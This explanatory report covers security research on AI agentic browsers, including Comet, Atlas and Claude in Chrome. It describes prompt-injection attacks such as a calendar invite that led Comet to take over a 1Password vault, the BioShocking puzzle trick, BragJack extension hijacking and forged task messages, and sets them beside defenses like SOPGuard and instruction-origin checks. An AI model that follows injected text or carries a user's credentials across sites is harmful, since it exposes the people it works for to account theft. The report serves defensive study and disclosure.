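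Comet entered a new password that the attacker had chosen. The website then offered a new Emergency Kit, a document that helps users get back into their accounts. Comet took the email address and Secret Key from it and sent them to the attacker inside another web address. The Secret Key is meant to stop an outsider who has only the password, but the website showed it to Comet because Comet was signed in as the user.

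The attacker now had everything needed to sign in from another computer, and the user's old password no longer worked. A password vault often holds much more than passwords. Zenity Labs mentions notes, API keys (credentials that programs use to access online services) and recovery codes, which can let someone bypass an account's second login step.

Multi-factor login, which requires something besides the password, would have stopped the takeover at the end, because the attacker would have had the new password and the Secret Key but not the extra factor. Single sign-on, in which an employer's system handles the login, would have stopped it earlier, because employees cannot reset the password without an administrator's approval. Neither would have prevented Comet from reading individual saved logins, because the user had already signed in before Comet opened the vault.

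### The dispute over responsibility

1Password finished its initial review on November 24, 2025, and decided that Zenity Labs had not found a vulnerability in its product. It published an advisory on January 30, 2026. Hall and Sen (2026), in *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, describe the problem as an "ecosystem-level risk" that arises when an AI agent reads untrusted content while it has a user's permissions. They argue that the attack did not break 1Password's encryption or bypass its security controls. According to them, several limits still applied:

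- Autofill enters a login only on sites that match the saved item.
- The extension can fill or access only one item at a time and has no command for exporting a whole vault.
- Credit cards and contact details require a confirmation that a web page cannot hide or cover.
- A locked extension cannot fill anything until the user unlocks it.

Most of these limits apply to the extension, but Comet did most of its work on the website. Hall and Sen acknowledge that an agent signed in to 1Password.com could view and edit items, open account pages and change settings. The extension asks for confirmation before it fills in a credit card, but this does not prevent an agent from reading the card's details in the vault. The restriction to one item at a time would slow an agent copying logins, but after a takeover the attacker could open the vault directly. Locking the extension beforehand would have blocked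 the attack as Zenity Labs demonstrated it.

The confirmation for contact details was also a weaker safeguard than the list suggests, because 1Password had introduced it in August 2025 as an option. The same advisory recommends that users turn it on.

In February 2026, a 1Password employee defended automatic sign-in more directly, after dragon1 complained that the extension opened the account's management pages without asking for a password. The employee called this "an intended feature" and argued that anyone able to unlock the extension already had full access to the account, so automatic sign-in gave them nothing new. That argument is reasonable for a person who knows the account password, but Comet was working in a browser where the user had unlocked the extension for some other purpose.

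Automatic sign-in also made the vault easier for an agent to reach. 1Password designed the extension's pop-up to run outside web pages, and says that only the user can open and control it. The vault on 1Password.com, however, is an ordinary web page with search boxes and buttons, which browser agents are built to operate. When dragon1 asked why 1Password did not ask for a password before showing the management pages, the employee eventually referred the customer to another thread and closed the discussion.

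The researchers and 1Password mostly agreed on the cause of the attack. Zenity Labs wrote that the problem came from the way AI browsers act within a user's session and was not specific to 1Password. Zenity (2026) reported that 1Password placed the root cause in Comet. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer, called the problem "an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems."

The disagreement was over 1Password's default settings. 1Password offered users protections but left long unlock periods and automatic sign-in on by default. Zenity Labs wrote, "The mitigations are opt-in. The risk is opt-out." Zenity profits when companies worry about AI agents, but its claim about the defaults is easy to check, and The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* also reported that users had to set up 1Password's protections manually.

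1Password could decide how much access an unlocked extension should give without another check, though it could not make Comet better at recognizing a stranger's instructions. It had more reason than most companies to be cautious because it had advertised its extension for use in Comet. A user who had read that announcement would have had little reason to look for extra security settings.

### How much each fix would have helped

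The two companies offered five main protections. Perplexity introduced its measures on February 13, 2026, and 1Password's were available earlier.

| Protection | Company | Status in March 2026 | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning off automatic sign-in | 1Password | Optional | Comet reaches a sign-in form instead of the vault |
| Asking before filling | 1Password | Optional for logins | The user has to approve any fill of the account password |
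| Stricter agent confirmations | Perplexity | Built into Comet | Comet may ask the user before a sensitive step |
| Better injection detection | Perplexity | Built into Comet | Comet may reject the instructions in the invitation |
| Blocking the agent on chosen sites | Perplexity | Optional | Comet cannot operate on 1Password.com if the user has blocked it |

#### 1Password's settings

Version 8.11.22 of the extension added the setting for automatic sign-in in December 2025, several weeks before the advisory. With the setting off, Comet would have had to enter the account password on 1Password.com. This might not have stopped it if the user had saved that password in the vault, because the extension could then offer to fill it in. The setting also doesn't affect a vault that the user has already opened on the website, which stays open until the website's own auto-lock ends the session.

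The "Ask before filling" setting adds confirmation prompts for logins. Zenity Labs lists it among 1Password's responses to the report, but 1Password had already introduced it in version 8.11.7 in August 2025, after the clickjacking research. Zenity Labs notes that the agent cannot see the prompt, which matters because an agent that could reach it might approve its own request.

On its own, this setting would have interrupted the account takeover, because Comet needed autofill to supply the current account password. It would not have prevented the theft of a single password. In that simpler attack, automatic sign-in had already opened the vault, and Comet read the password without filling anything. The two settings therefore protect the vault much better together, and Zenity Labs concluded that turning on both would have made the attack impossible.

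Hall and Sen also recommend shorter lock timeouts and advise users to lock the extension when they browse untrusted content. Locking works as long as the extension stays locked, but it is hard to combine with an agent because almost every task involves a page or message that someone else wrote. A user who unlocks the extension to help the agent with one login makes the rest of the vault available again. For businesses, 1Password lets administrators enforce lock settings for a whole team and control whether its members may use automatic sign-in.

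#### Perplexity's measures

A stricter confirmation helps only if Comet recognizes that a step is sensitive. Changing an account password should be easy to recognize. Opening a web address is harder, because browser agents do it all the time and the injected instructions presented it as the last step in accepting a meeting. Frequent prompts also lead to what Zenity Labs calls decision fatigue, where people start approving requests without reading them.

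Better detection of prompt injection probably makes this particular invitation less effective, but attackers can write another, and Zenity Labs expects them to keep finding wording that gets through. In June 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm LayerX had gotten several AI browsers, including Comet, to bypass their guardrails. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) said that all six tools in LayerX's tests had leaked data.

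Perplexity's strongest measure, according to Zenity Labs, is the option to block Comet's agent on chosen sites. If the user had blocked 1Password.com, Comet could not have worked there, whether or not the AI model recognized the invitation as an attack.

It relies on the user to think of each sensitive site and add it to a list. For the same reason, Hardy rejected a rule protecting one named file. Even if 1Password's website were completely blocked, the agent could still use autofill on other sites, such as the user's bank.

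Software blocks can also be bypassed. Perplexity separately barred Comet from opening local files, but according to Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, the researchers got around that block twice.

### Changes to the defaults since publication

1Password has since gone further than its advisory did by disabling automatic sign-in to 1Password.com. In July 2026, a customer reported in *'Unlock 1Password.com using the extension' function missing* (hegguardo, 2026) that the feature had stopped working and its setting had disappeared. A 1Password employee confirmed on July 28 that the company had temporarily disabled it "while we complete some additional work behind the scenes," so users would have to unlock 1Password.com manually. The customer said the support team had also told them that 1Password was adding safeguards and hoped to bring the feature back, but gave no date.

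1Password did not say whether Zenity Labs' research had prompted the decision. Another possible reason is that a researcher, Guy Fischman, had reported a different weakness in the same feature. The extension would give authentication details to any page on 1Password's domains, including marketing pages whose content came from outside platforms. An attacker who compromised one of those pages could have requested the details from the extension. 1Password said that no such compromise had occurred. In version 8.12.21, it restricted the feature to the pages that handle sign-in and added a check on its servers. Neither change would have stopped Comet, which used the genuine sign-in page.

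Disabling automatic sign-in removes an important step from the attack for everyone, including people who never read the advisory, but it is less complete than the two settings Zenity Labs recommended. If the account password is in the vault and "Ask before filling" is off, an agent might still get the extension to fill in the sign-in form. The feature may have returned since July, though the notes for extension version 8.12.48 (December 1, 2026), collected in Releasebot's *1Password Release Notes*, do not mention it.

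1Password changed the extension again the day after its employee's reply. *1Password in the browser 8.12.32-26* (1P_SimonH, 2026) reports that the extension now blocks pasting the account's Secret Key into a website. This should help people who are asked for the key on a fake support page. It would probably not have affected the Comet attack, in which the agent put the key into a web address without pasting it into a page. The same release added a system for Claude to request logins, and 1Password removes the extension's menus and prompts from any tab that an agent is controlling through that system.

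Comet's defaults appear to have changed less. When Zenity Labs published its research in March 2026, site blocking was available, but users still had to add 1Password.com themselves. Zenity Labs urged both companies to turn on their strongest protections by default.

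## How far inherited access reaches: tests of commercial agentic browsers

The attack on the 1Password vault used one method in one browser. In 2026, other researchers tested more products to find out what an agent can read with its user's access, and whether it will carry that information from one site to another. The products differed widely. Some agents could not see a page embedded in another page, while others could read a password the browser displayed only as dots.

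### Four ways for data to cross a boundary

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, a report from a security company, divides an agentic browser and its surroundings into four "trust zones". These are the agent's chat, the servers of the company that runs the AI model, the websites where the user has private data, and the rest of the internet. The same-origin policy keeps the websites apart, but the agent's tools can move data between all four zones. The company names four risky movements:

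- In an injection, text from outside enters the chat.
- In "context in", private data from a website enters the chat.
- In "reverse context in", something from the chat changes the user's state on a website, for example by signing in to an account.
- In "context out", data from the chat leaves in a request to an outside server.

In one test, Trail of Bits wrote text telling an agent to open a site where the user was signed in, find the user's name in the greeting, and open a web address containing that name. This worked because the agent's requests automatically carried the user's cookies. In another test, a malicious page led the agent to open a login link that silently signed the user in to the attacker's account. A user who did not notice might then enter private information there. Trail of Bits did not name the browsers it tested because their vendors declined to coordinate disclosure.

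Stealing a single password from the vault combined an injection, context in and context out. The account takeover added the reverse movement, because Comet also changed the user's password on the website.

### What seven agentic browsers could read

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington tested seven named products in late January and early February. They built simple pages listing animals that a fictional person called Alice liked: cats on the main page, horses on a page embedded in it from another origin, and koalas on a page in another tab. They asked each agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read the embedded page. To test password fields, they typed a word into one and asked the agent what it contained.

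The table shows what each agent read and whether it would type into a page when the user asked. Atlas has two rows because it behaved differently in Agent Mode, which let it operate pages. Claude for Chrome is the study's name for Claude in Chrome.

| Agent | Embedded page from another origin | Tab from another origin | Text the user had typed | Masked password | Typing on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
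| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | Yes | No | After switching to Agent Mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, if logged in | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No |
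| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

A "yes" means that the agent performed the tested action at least once. When an agent failed, the researchers tried at least three times in fresh chats, so a "no" does not prove that the agent was incapable, as it may have had the access and refused to use it.

That difference matters because an attacker can sometimes get past a model's refusal. Firefox's limit was in the program itself. Its agent received a page's text only when the user clicked a "Summarize page" button, and that text left out any embedded pages, so no injection could make the model repeat their contents. Atlas's limit may have depended on the model's behavior, since outside Agent Mode it sometimes included embedded pages in its summaries during early experiments but stopped doing so in the main tests.

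Copilot in Edge was the only agent that freely read tabs from different origins, but it could not type into pages or click on them. An attacker would therefore have had fewer ways to make it send what it had read elsewhere.

#### Passwords behind dots

A password field hides its contents from someone looking over the user's shoulder, but the browser still holds the actual characters. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode both reported a word hidden in such a field. Claude said it had read the DOM, the browser's internal representation of the page.

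This is a problem for password managers because autofill puts a password into the same kind of field. Roesner and Kohlbrenner typed their test word by hand, without a password manager, but an agent that can read a typed password can probably read a filled one too. The address check would not help, since the password would be on the correct site. By default, 1Password submits the form immediately, which leaves the agent little time to read the password. If the user turns that off, the password can stay in the field for as long as the page is open.

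Comet did not read the masked word, but masking gave little protection in the vault attack because Comet clicked the button to reveal the password.

### A full attack on Atlas

Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed a cross-origin attack only on Atlas in Agent Mode. Their page embedded a page from another origin and contained instructions to include the embedded page in any summary and enter the summary into a form. When the user asked for a summary, Atlas followed the instructions, and the form automatically sent the text to the attacker's server.

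The same-origin policy would have stopped a script on the outer page from doing this. The attack also worked in reverse, with the embedded page stealing from the page around it.

The second version is more realistic. An attacker would find it hard to embed a victim's bank account, because sites with private information often refuse to appear inside other sites, and browsers may withhold the user's cookies from embedded pages. But an advertisement on a page showing private email is already embedded where the attacker would want it. Both demonstrations used a simplified injection and harmless test pages, so they show that Atlas could carry the data but not how often a real attack would succeed.

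#### The conditions in three other browsers

Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could all read an embedded page and type into the page around it, which gave them the access needed for the same attack. The researchers did not find an injection that worked on them. All three declined to follow the embedded page's instructions, even when the user told them to.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not try to write sophisticated injections, so these refusals are weak evidence of safety. They do show that the agent's resistance to prompt injection was the last defense keeping sites separate in these three browsers. An ordinary browser prevents a malicious page from reading another site, whatever the page's text says.

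Besides reading data, an attacker could use the same access to submit forms on another site, much like cross-site request forgery, by injecting an instruction for the agent to follow. Unlike the other agents, Claude for Chrome could also insert its own JavaScript into a page, including an embedded one, because it was an extension with permission on every site. The browser treats such a script much like the site's own code. In one demonstration, an embedded page contained a request to change the page around it, and Claude made the change with JavaScript after the user confirmed.

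Some agents also carried information between sites in their memory. Near the end of the experiments, Comet correctly listed seven of Alice's favorite animals from pages and chats it had seen earlier. An attacker could exploit this without an injection. For example, a phishing site could display a false phone number for the user's bank, and an agent that remembers the number but not where it came from may later give it to the user. The researchers describe this attack but did not test it.

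#### How the vendors responded

On their project page, last updated on April 15, 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner say they gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings and sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic had not replied.

The project page lists Firefox both among the vendors that declined and among those that had not replied. According to the University of Washington's news article, Perplexity declined and Firefox did not respond, so the page's first mention of Firefox should probably read "Perplexity".

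The researchers advise users to be particularly careful with Claude for Chrome because it can insert JavaScript. They consider Brave, Edge and Firefox safer. Microsoft, which makes Edge, helped fund the work through gifts, but the pages and prompts are public, so anyone can repeat the tests.

### How often agents leak data between sites

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested what agentic browsers could do, so a single success was enough to show an ability. The SOPBench benchmark measures how often violations occur. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, call the page where data starts the source and the page where it ends up the sink. A violation occurs when software moves data between pages with different origins without the user's authorization, so copying and pasting by hand does not count.

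In the main test, the user first asks the agent to do something on a source page, such as an airline account, which leaves private details in the agent's history. The user then gives it an ordinary task on a sink page, such as replying to a comment on Reddit. The sink page contains planted instructions to include the private details in what the agent writes. The agent does not need to see both pages at once, so hiding embedded pages from it would not prevent this leak.

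SOPBench has ten kinds of source, including banking, email and insurance, and five kinds of sink. Most are synthetic pages, which kept real data and live websites out of the experiment. The researchers ran each of the 50 pairings 100 times on three open-source browsers, but only three times on Comet and Atlas, which they had to operate by hand. They counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker had requested, so the rates may be somewhat low because they exclude partial leaks.

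Across all the pairings, Atlas leaked the requested data in 99 of 150 runs. Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three runs per pairing are too few to compare, say, banking with email, but leaks were common overall in both browsers.

In those same tests, Google Forms was the worst sink, with agents leaking data in 28 to 30 of the 30 runs on each setup. The attacker owned the form and could write all of its text, and a form also gives an agent an ordinary reason to enter personal details. Agents leaked data less often on Reddit, where the attacker controlled only a post or comment. BrowserOS, one of the open-source browsers, leaked data there in about 20 percent of runs with GPT-5.4. The rate rose to just over 50 percent when the researchers used one AI model to rewrite the injection repeatedly and another to score each attempt and explain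 why it had failed.

#### Leaks without an attacker

The researchers also tested BrowserOS without any injected text. They embedded the source page in the sink page, then asked BrowserOS to write a summary of the whole page in a text box. It copied data across origins every time.

That result is less serious than it sounds, because the embedded page is part of what the user asked the agent to summarize, and an agent that does the job properly will usually commit a violation. But the user may not realize that the page contains material from another site, and whoever runs the outer page can read the text box. When BrowserOS visited the two pages one after the other with no injection, the researchers found no violations, so the danger in the main test came from the injected text.

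### How SOPGuard tracks where data came from

The same researchers built a defense called SOPGuard and added it to BrowserOS. It works in four steps.

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the data with that page's origin.
2. When the agent produces something new from the data, the result inherits the labels of everything that went into it.
3. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin.
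4. If any label differs, SOPGuard stops the action and asks the user to approve or deny it.

Suppose an agent reads a balance from a bank and a fare from an airline, then works out how much money the user will have left. The answer appears on neither site, but it depends on both. If *J* is the set of earlier items used to produce a new item *r*, then the labels of *r* are

O(*r*) = ⋃ O(*j*), for every *j* in *J*.

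Working out what belongs in *J* is difficult. A cautious system could assume that everything the agent has read influenced everything it writes. Trail of Bits proposes a strict rule of this kind for web requests. An agent whose chat contains no outside material could send requests anywhere, one that has read a single origin could contact only that origin, and one that has read several could send none. The rule does not rely on an AI model's judgment, but it would stop an agent from comparing prices at two shops and then placing an order.

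SOPGuard has the agent's own model identify which earlier items it used. Wang and colleagues compared the model's answers with labels assigned by people. Their score was the number of labels the two sets shared, divided by the number of distinct labels across both, so a perfect match scored 1. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955 with data from two to ten origins. Assuming that every page had contributed was much less accurate and would have caused many unnecessary prompts.

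SOPGuard therefore combines an exact comparison of origins with labels guessed by a model that has also read the attacker's text. The researchers tried injections designed to confuse the labeling as well as steal the data. Handwritten injections made almost no difference, while automatically improved ones raised the violation rate slightly and needed many more attempts.

#### What SOPGuard cost

With SOPGuard, BrowserOS's violation rate fell to zero, and its scores on ordinary web tasks barely changed. For example, with GPT-5.4 it scored 0.324 on the Mind2Web benchmark, compared with 0.328 without SOPGuard. The differences were not statistically significant, although a small loss would be hard to detect with only five runs per setting. Tasks took between 2.07 and 5.79 percent longer, or less than three seconds on a Mind2Web task that lasted over two minutes. The extra calls to the model also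 cost money, but the paper gives no figure.

The count of zero violations excludes any suspicious transfer that SOPGuard paused and the user then approved. The experiment does not show how often people would approve a malicious one.

The implementation also runs its check when the agent uses tools that write to pages. Comet sent the stolen vault password to the attacker by opening a web address, so a defense against that attack would also have to check the addresses the agent opens. Trail of Bits regards any tool that can make a request as a possible way to leak data. It leaked data through Google searches and by having an agent look up nonexistent subdomains of Wikipedia.

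### BioShocking: credentials in exchange for winning a game

On June 29, 2026, LayerX published an attack called BioShocking, named after a video game whose main character has been brainwashed. It worked on all six tools tested: Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Chrome extension.

The user visits a malicious page and asks the agent to solve its puzzle. The first question is 2 + 2, and the page rejects 4 and accepts 5. Once the agent has learned that wrong answers win, the next step is to open another page and copy the contents of a text box. That page redirects to a repository on GitHub, where the user is signed in. The agent copies what it finds there and submits it as its next answer.

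The data was a username and password for SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers. LayerX had put them in a plaintext file in a test repository. The agents did not touch a password manager's vault or use autofill, although headlines about browsers revealing passwords might suggest that they had. Storing these credentials in a password manager could not have protected them, because they were also in a file that the agent could read.

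The redirect is another example of the confused deputy problem. The attacker chose the address, and the agent opened it using the user's GitHub session. A permission prompt showing the site that had loaded might have exposed the trick, since solving a puzzle doesn't obviously require access to a private repository. LayerX recommends asking the user before an agent reads data from a signed-in account.

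LayerX did not report how many times it tried the attack on each tool, so its results cannot be compared with SOPBench's rates. The company, which Akamai has acquired, sells browser security, so it benefits when customers worry about AI browsers. But its report describes the steps in enough detail to show what leaked and why.

Most of the vendors had not fixed the problem when LayerX published:

| Vendor | Date of LayerX's report | Status |
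|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 30, 2025 | Fixed |
| Anthropic | January 26, 2026 | Patch failed |
| Perplexity | October 20, 2025 | Closed or ignored |
| Fellou, Genspark and Sigmabrowser | October 30, 2025 | No response |

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers* says vendors were told about the attack in October, but LayerX's list shows that Anthropic was told almost three months later. ThaiCERT agrees that Anthropic tried to fix its extension and that the attack still worked afterward.

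### What an agent loses when it can read less

Firefox AI Mode was the safest agent in the University of Washington's study and also the least capable. It could summarize a page but could not fill in a form. Brave, Edge and Firefox kept their agents from reading embedded pages, even those from the same origin, which the same-origin policy would have allowed. This restriction also limits what the agents can do, because websites use embedded pages for ordinary features such as payment forms and maps.

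A browser could instead let the agent read widely but without the user's cookies. Trail of Bits recommends this as a short-term measure, running the agent's tools in a separate browser instance. An injection could then reach public pages but not the user's email. The agent also could not check an order or answer a message unless the user signed in again there. Trail of Bits also suggests replacing general web tools with a separate tool for each service, such as Gmail. This would limit what an attacker can use, but a vendor might have to build dozens of tools, and the agent would struggle with unfamiliar sites.

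SOPGuard restricts the agent less because it checks what the agent writes, not what it reads. However, the user has to answer a prompt whenever a task requires two sites. Someone who asks an agent to copy a delivery address from a shop into a message to a friend would get a prompt, even though they had already asked for the transfer.

### What has changed since the tests

ChatGPT Atlas, the only browser on which Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed their attack, no longer exists as a product. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* said Atlas would stop working on August 9, 2026, less than six weeks after LayerX reported that OpenAI had fixed BioShocking there. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) describes the shutdown as a reshuffle that moves Atlas's agentic features into the ChatGPT desktop app.

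None of the three sets of tests covers that app. Its built-in browser starts separate from the user's Chrome profile, so it lacks many of the sessions that Atlas could use. This separation may shrink over time, because OpenAI says the built-in browser supports sign-in, autofill, password management and its own extensions. OpenAI's Chrome extension, however, still works in the user's Chrome profile.

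Anthropic has added checks to Claude in Chrome and relaxed one of its site restrictions. During the University of Washington study, Anthropic blocked Claude from sensitive sites such as banks. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* now says that Claude asks for permission before opening financial sites. One classifier looks for prompt injections in incoming content, and another checks each action before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, if the first classifier finds a likely attack, it warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion.

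Anthropic reports that attacks succeed less than 0.08 percent of the time in its internal tests. This figure is not directly comparable to the much higher rates in SOPBench, which used different attacks and tested a Claude model only inside Comet. The protection also depends on the user's settings. Anthropic warns that in "Skip all approvals" mode, nothing checks Claude's actions automatically. Anthropic's safety guidance recommends a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts, but it does not address masked password fields.

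Perplexity changed Comet in February, shortly after the University of Washington's tests, but SOPBench, published in June, still found Comet leaking data in most runs. Chrome with Gemini could not type into a page in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's first experiments, but it gained that ability during their testing, when Google released Auto Browse in late January. Google has also described a system for limiting the agent to origins related to its task.

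## When other software poses as the user: BragJack and the site-isolation study

A website often cannot tell whether a request came from the user or an agent. Likewise, an agent often cannot tell whether an instruction came from its user or from other software in the browser. In a prompt injection, the attacker's text reaches the AI model as part of a page or message, and the model may detect that it is unrelated to the task. If a program sends text through the channel meant for the user's instructions, the model has much less basis for detecting the attack, because the text arrives as the task itself.

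### BragJack: one extension and five AI assistants

The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (September 16, 2026) describes a set of attacks called BragJack. Gal Weizman of Forever Security used one browser extension to take over the AI assistants in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome. These were demonstrations, and the researchers reported no real attacks.

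BragJack works only if the victim has already installed the attacker's extension. The extension needs two common permissions that ad blockers also use, one to change web pages and one to change the browser's network traffic.

In all five products, an AI model on the vendor's servers decides what to do, and a component inside the browser does it. The component accepts commands from only one web page, which belongs to the vendor. That page is gemini.google.com in Chrome and perplexity.ai in Comet. Extensions cannot command the component directly, but they can change web pages, including this one. Weizman's extension put its own code into that page, and the component carried out the code's commands as if they came from the vendor.

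Weizman had published the Chrome attack separately in March. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains why it counted as a flaw. Extensions are allowed to change the Gemini website in an ordinary tab, where the site has no unusual powers. But when Chrome loaded the same site in its Gemini panel, it also gave the site access to local files, screenshots, the camera and the microphone. An extension that changed the site there gained this access too, and the user only had to open the panel.

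The table shows what Forever Security reported for each product.

| Product | Control of the agent | Local files | Other access gained | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | No | Yes | Camera, microphone, screenshots, browser profile | Fixed in January 2026; $7,000 bounty |
| Comet | Yes | Yes | Screenshots, browser profile, browsing history | $7,000 bounty |
| Edge | Yes | No | None listed | Fixed on July 2, 2026; $5,000 bounty |
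| Opera Neon | Yes | No | None listed | $900 bounty |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | No | None listed | $600 bounty |

Google fixed the flaw a few weeks before it released Auto Browse, which let Gemini act on web pages. That is probably why Chrome has a "no" for control of the agent.

In one demonstration, a hijacked agent summarized the user's emails and sent the summary to the attacker. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, calls the technique "prompt forcing", because the extension gives the agent a complete instruction and does not have to hide one in a page. An extension with permission to change every website could already read an email that the user had opened, but it could now also make the agent open and search the mailbox. Access to the camera and local files was a bigger gain, since permission to change web pages covers neither.

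Google and Microsoft fixed their browsers. The other three vendors paid bounties, which suggests that they accepted the reports but does not show that they released fixes. Their cases also rely on Forever Security's own account, because only the Chrome and Edge flaws are in the public CVE list of known vulnerabilities.

BragJack is harder to carry out than an attack by email because it requires a malicious extension. However, Unit 42 notes that attackers have bought or hijacked legitimate extensions and then sent malicious updates to existing users. 1Password's security model assumes that users trust their other extensions, but an extension that was safe when installed could become malicious after an update. Forever Security's list does not include opening a password vault, but an attacker in control of an agent could try the steps that Comet followed on 1Password.com.

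### The missing check in nine agents

BragJack bypassed a rule about which page could issue commands, but many smaller products had no such rule. At the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Lee and colleagues presented a study of two open-source agentic browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven agentic extensions: Nanobrowser, Sider, Eko, Magical, WebPilot, HARPA AI and Bardeen. Some only summarize pages, while others can carry out tasks. Sider alone had about six million users.

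In most of these products, an instruction takes the following path:

1. The user types it into the task panel.
2. The panel sends it in a message to the extension's background script, which runs in a separate process from any web page.
3. The background script adds the instruction to a query and sends the query to the AI model.
4. The model replies with actions, such as reading a page or entering text, and the background script has them carried out.

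The weakness is in the second step. The extension's content scripts, which run inside web pages, can also send messages to the background script. In Nanobrowser, for example, the background script treated any message labeled as a new task as the user's instruction, without checking whether it came from the task panel.

#### What the attack assumes

Scripts on an ordinary web page cannot use this message channel, so the attack assumes that the attacker has already exploited a memory bug in the browser to take over the process that displays the malicious page. The attacker can then run any code in that process and send messages that appear to come from the extension's content script.

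That condition is demanding but realistic. Lee and colleagues counted the vulnerabilities disclosed in Chrome from 2023 to 2025 and found that, on average, at least one every two months allowed this kind of takeover. They tested their attacks on an older version of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, using two known bugs. Those bugs would not have affected someone with an updated browser.

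In a browser without an agent, site isolation would limit the damage, because the attacker would control only one page's process and would need a second bug, usually much harder to find, to reach the user's other sites. With an agent installed, the attacker can tell the agent to visit those sites.

#### What the forged instructions could do

Forged instructions worked on every product except WebPilot, one of the nine, which could only read and summarize certain pages. The damage depended on what each agent could normally do. An attacker could make BrowserOS, Nanobrowser and Eko open addresses, click buttons and type, but could only make Sider read pages.

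In one demonstration, the user was signed in to a test copy of HotCRP, a website where researchers submit papers. The attacker's page told BrowserOS to download the user's paper, summarize its abstract and open a web address containing the summary. Comet had sent out the vault password in the same way.

A second attack stole data that the agents had stored in the browser, and it worked on all nine products, including WebPilot. It obtained the key for the user's AI service from seven products, chat histories from five, and an email address from three. The researchers then used both attacks together on Nanobrowser. They stole a chat history in which the user had been looking for job candidates, had the agent write a phishing email about recruitment, and sent it from the user's Gmail account.

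When the paper went to print, BrowserOS had addressed the problems and the researchers were waiting for the other vendors to respond.

### How to check where an instruction came from

The first of Lee and colleagues' four guidelines is to check the source of every instruction. The browser's main process already attaches an origin to each message, and a compromised page cannot change it. The background script should accept an instruction only if the origin is the extension's own and the sender's address is that of the task panel. A forged message would carry the origin of the attacker's page and fail the check. The researchers' example takes only a few lines of code. A password manager cannot check clicks this way because they carry no comparable label.

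The second guideline is to keep content scripts out of the extension's storage. A content script that needs data should ask the background script, which should release only data on a list of harmless items, such as the user's color theme. HARPA AI shows why the list is necessary. It kept its data in a database that content scripts could not open, but it let them request entries by message, and the attacker used those messages to request the data.

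The third guideline is to keep that list short and do sensitive work in the background. Sider let its content scripts read the key for the user's AI service only to check whether a model was available. The background script could have checked this without exposing the key to web pages.

These checks have to remain in place when the product changes. After the researchers reported their findings, BrowserOS stopped sending instructions to a background script and began sending them as web requests to a small server program on the user's computer. Lee and colleagues found that an attacker's page could send forged requests to this server too. The new attack was easier because it did not require a browser bug. It resembled cross-site request forgery, since the server acted on a request without checking which page had sent it.

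### What a verified source proves

An instruction that passes the first check came from the task panel, but a person may not have typed it. A program that sends keystrokes through the operating system could type into the panel, and the message would still have the right origin.

The check also fails if the attacker's code runs inside the trusted component, as it did in BragJack. The commands came from the vendor's real page, but the extension had added the code that sent them.

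LayerX had found a similar flaw in Claude in Chrome a few months earlier. According to IANS Research's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome Extension Allows Threat Actors to Hijack AI Agents* (2026), any other extension, even one without special permissions, could give Claude instructions and change the labels around passwords and other sensitive data. VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious add-ons hijack AI actions* explains that the malicious extension ran its code in a claude.ai page, and Claude's extension trusted messages from that page.

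LayerX recommends that agents check the sender's identity as well as the origin, and that each approval apply to one specific action and work only once. An attacker who captured an approval for one email could not reuse it to send another. But code running inside the trusted page might still be able to request a new approval, so these measures work best when the user gives approval somewhere the page cannot reach.

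#### Why injected text still gets through

Suppose a user types "summarize my unread email" into the task panel. The instruction is genuine and passes the check. The agent then opens the inbox, where one email contains instructions from an attacker. The agent has to read that email to do what the user asked, so the attacker's text reaches the model. The check doesn't prevent this because no one has forged a message to the background script.

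Popular products still had this problem in the summer of 2026. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reported that Zenity Labs had attacked five AI browsers at the Black Hat security conference, including Claude in Chrome, Chrome with Gemini and Comet. An email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post could make them act against their users. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) describes instructions that a person could not see but that reached Comet's model through a screenshot of a page.

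#### Checking the action as well as the instruction

Lee and colleagues' fourth guideline is to defend against injected text by checking the agent's actions before it takes them. Nanobrowser and BrowserOS both use a planner, which decides on the next stage of a task, and a navigator, which chooses each click or page to open. The researchers stopped the planner from seeing web pages, so that injected text could not change the plan. They also added another AI model as a guardrail, which compared each action the navigator chose with the user's instruction, the plan and the earlier actions before the agent carried it out.

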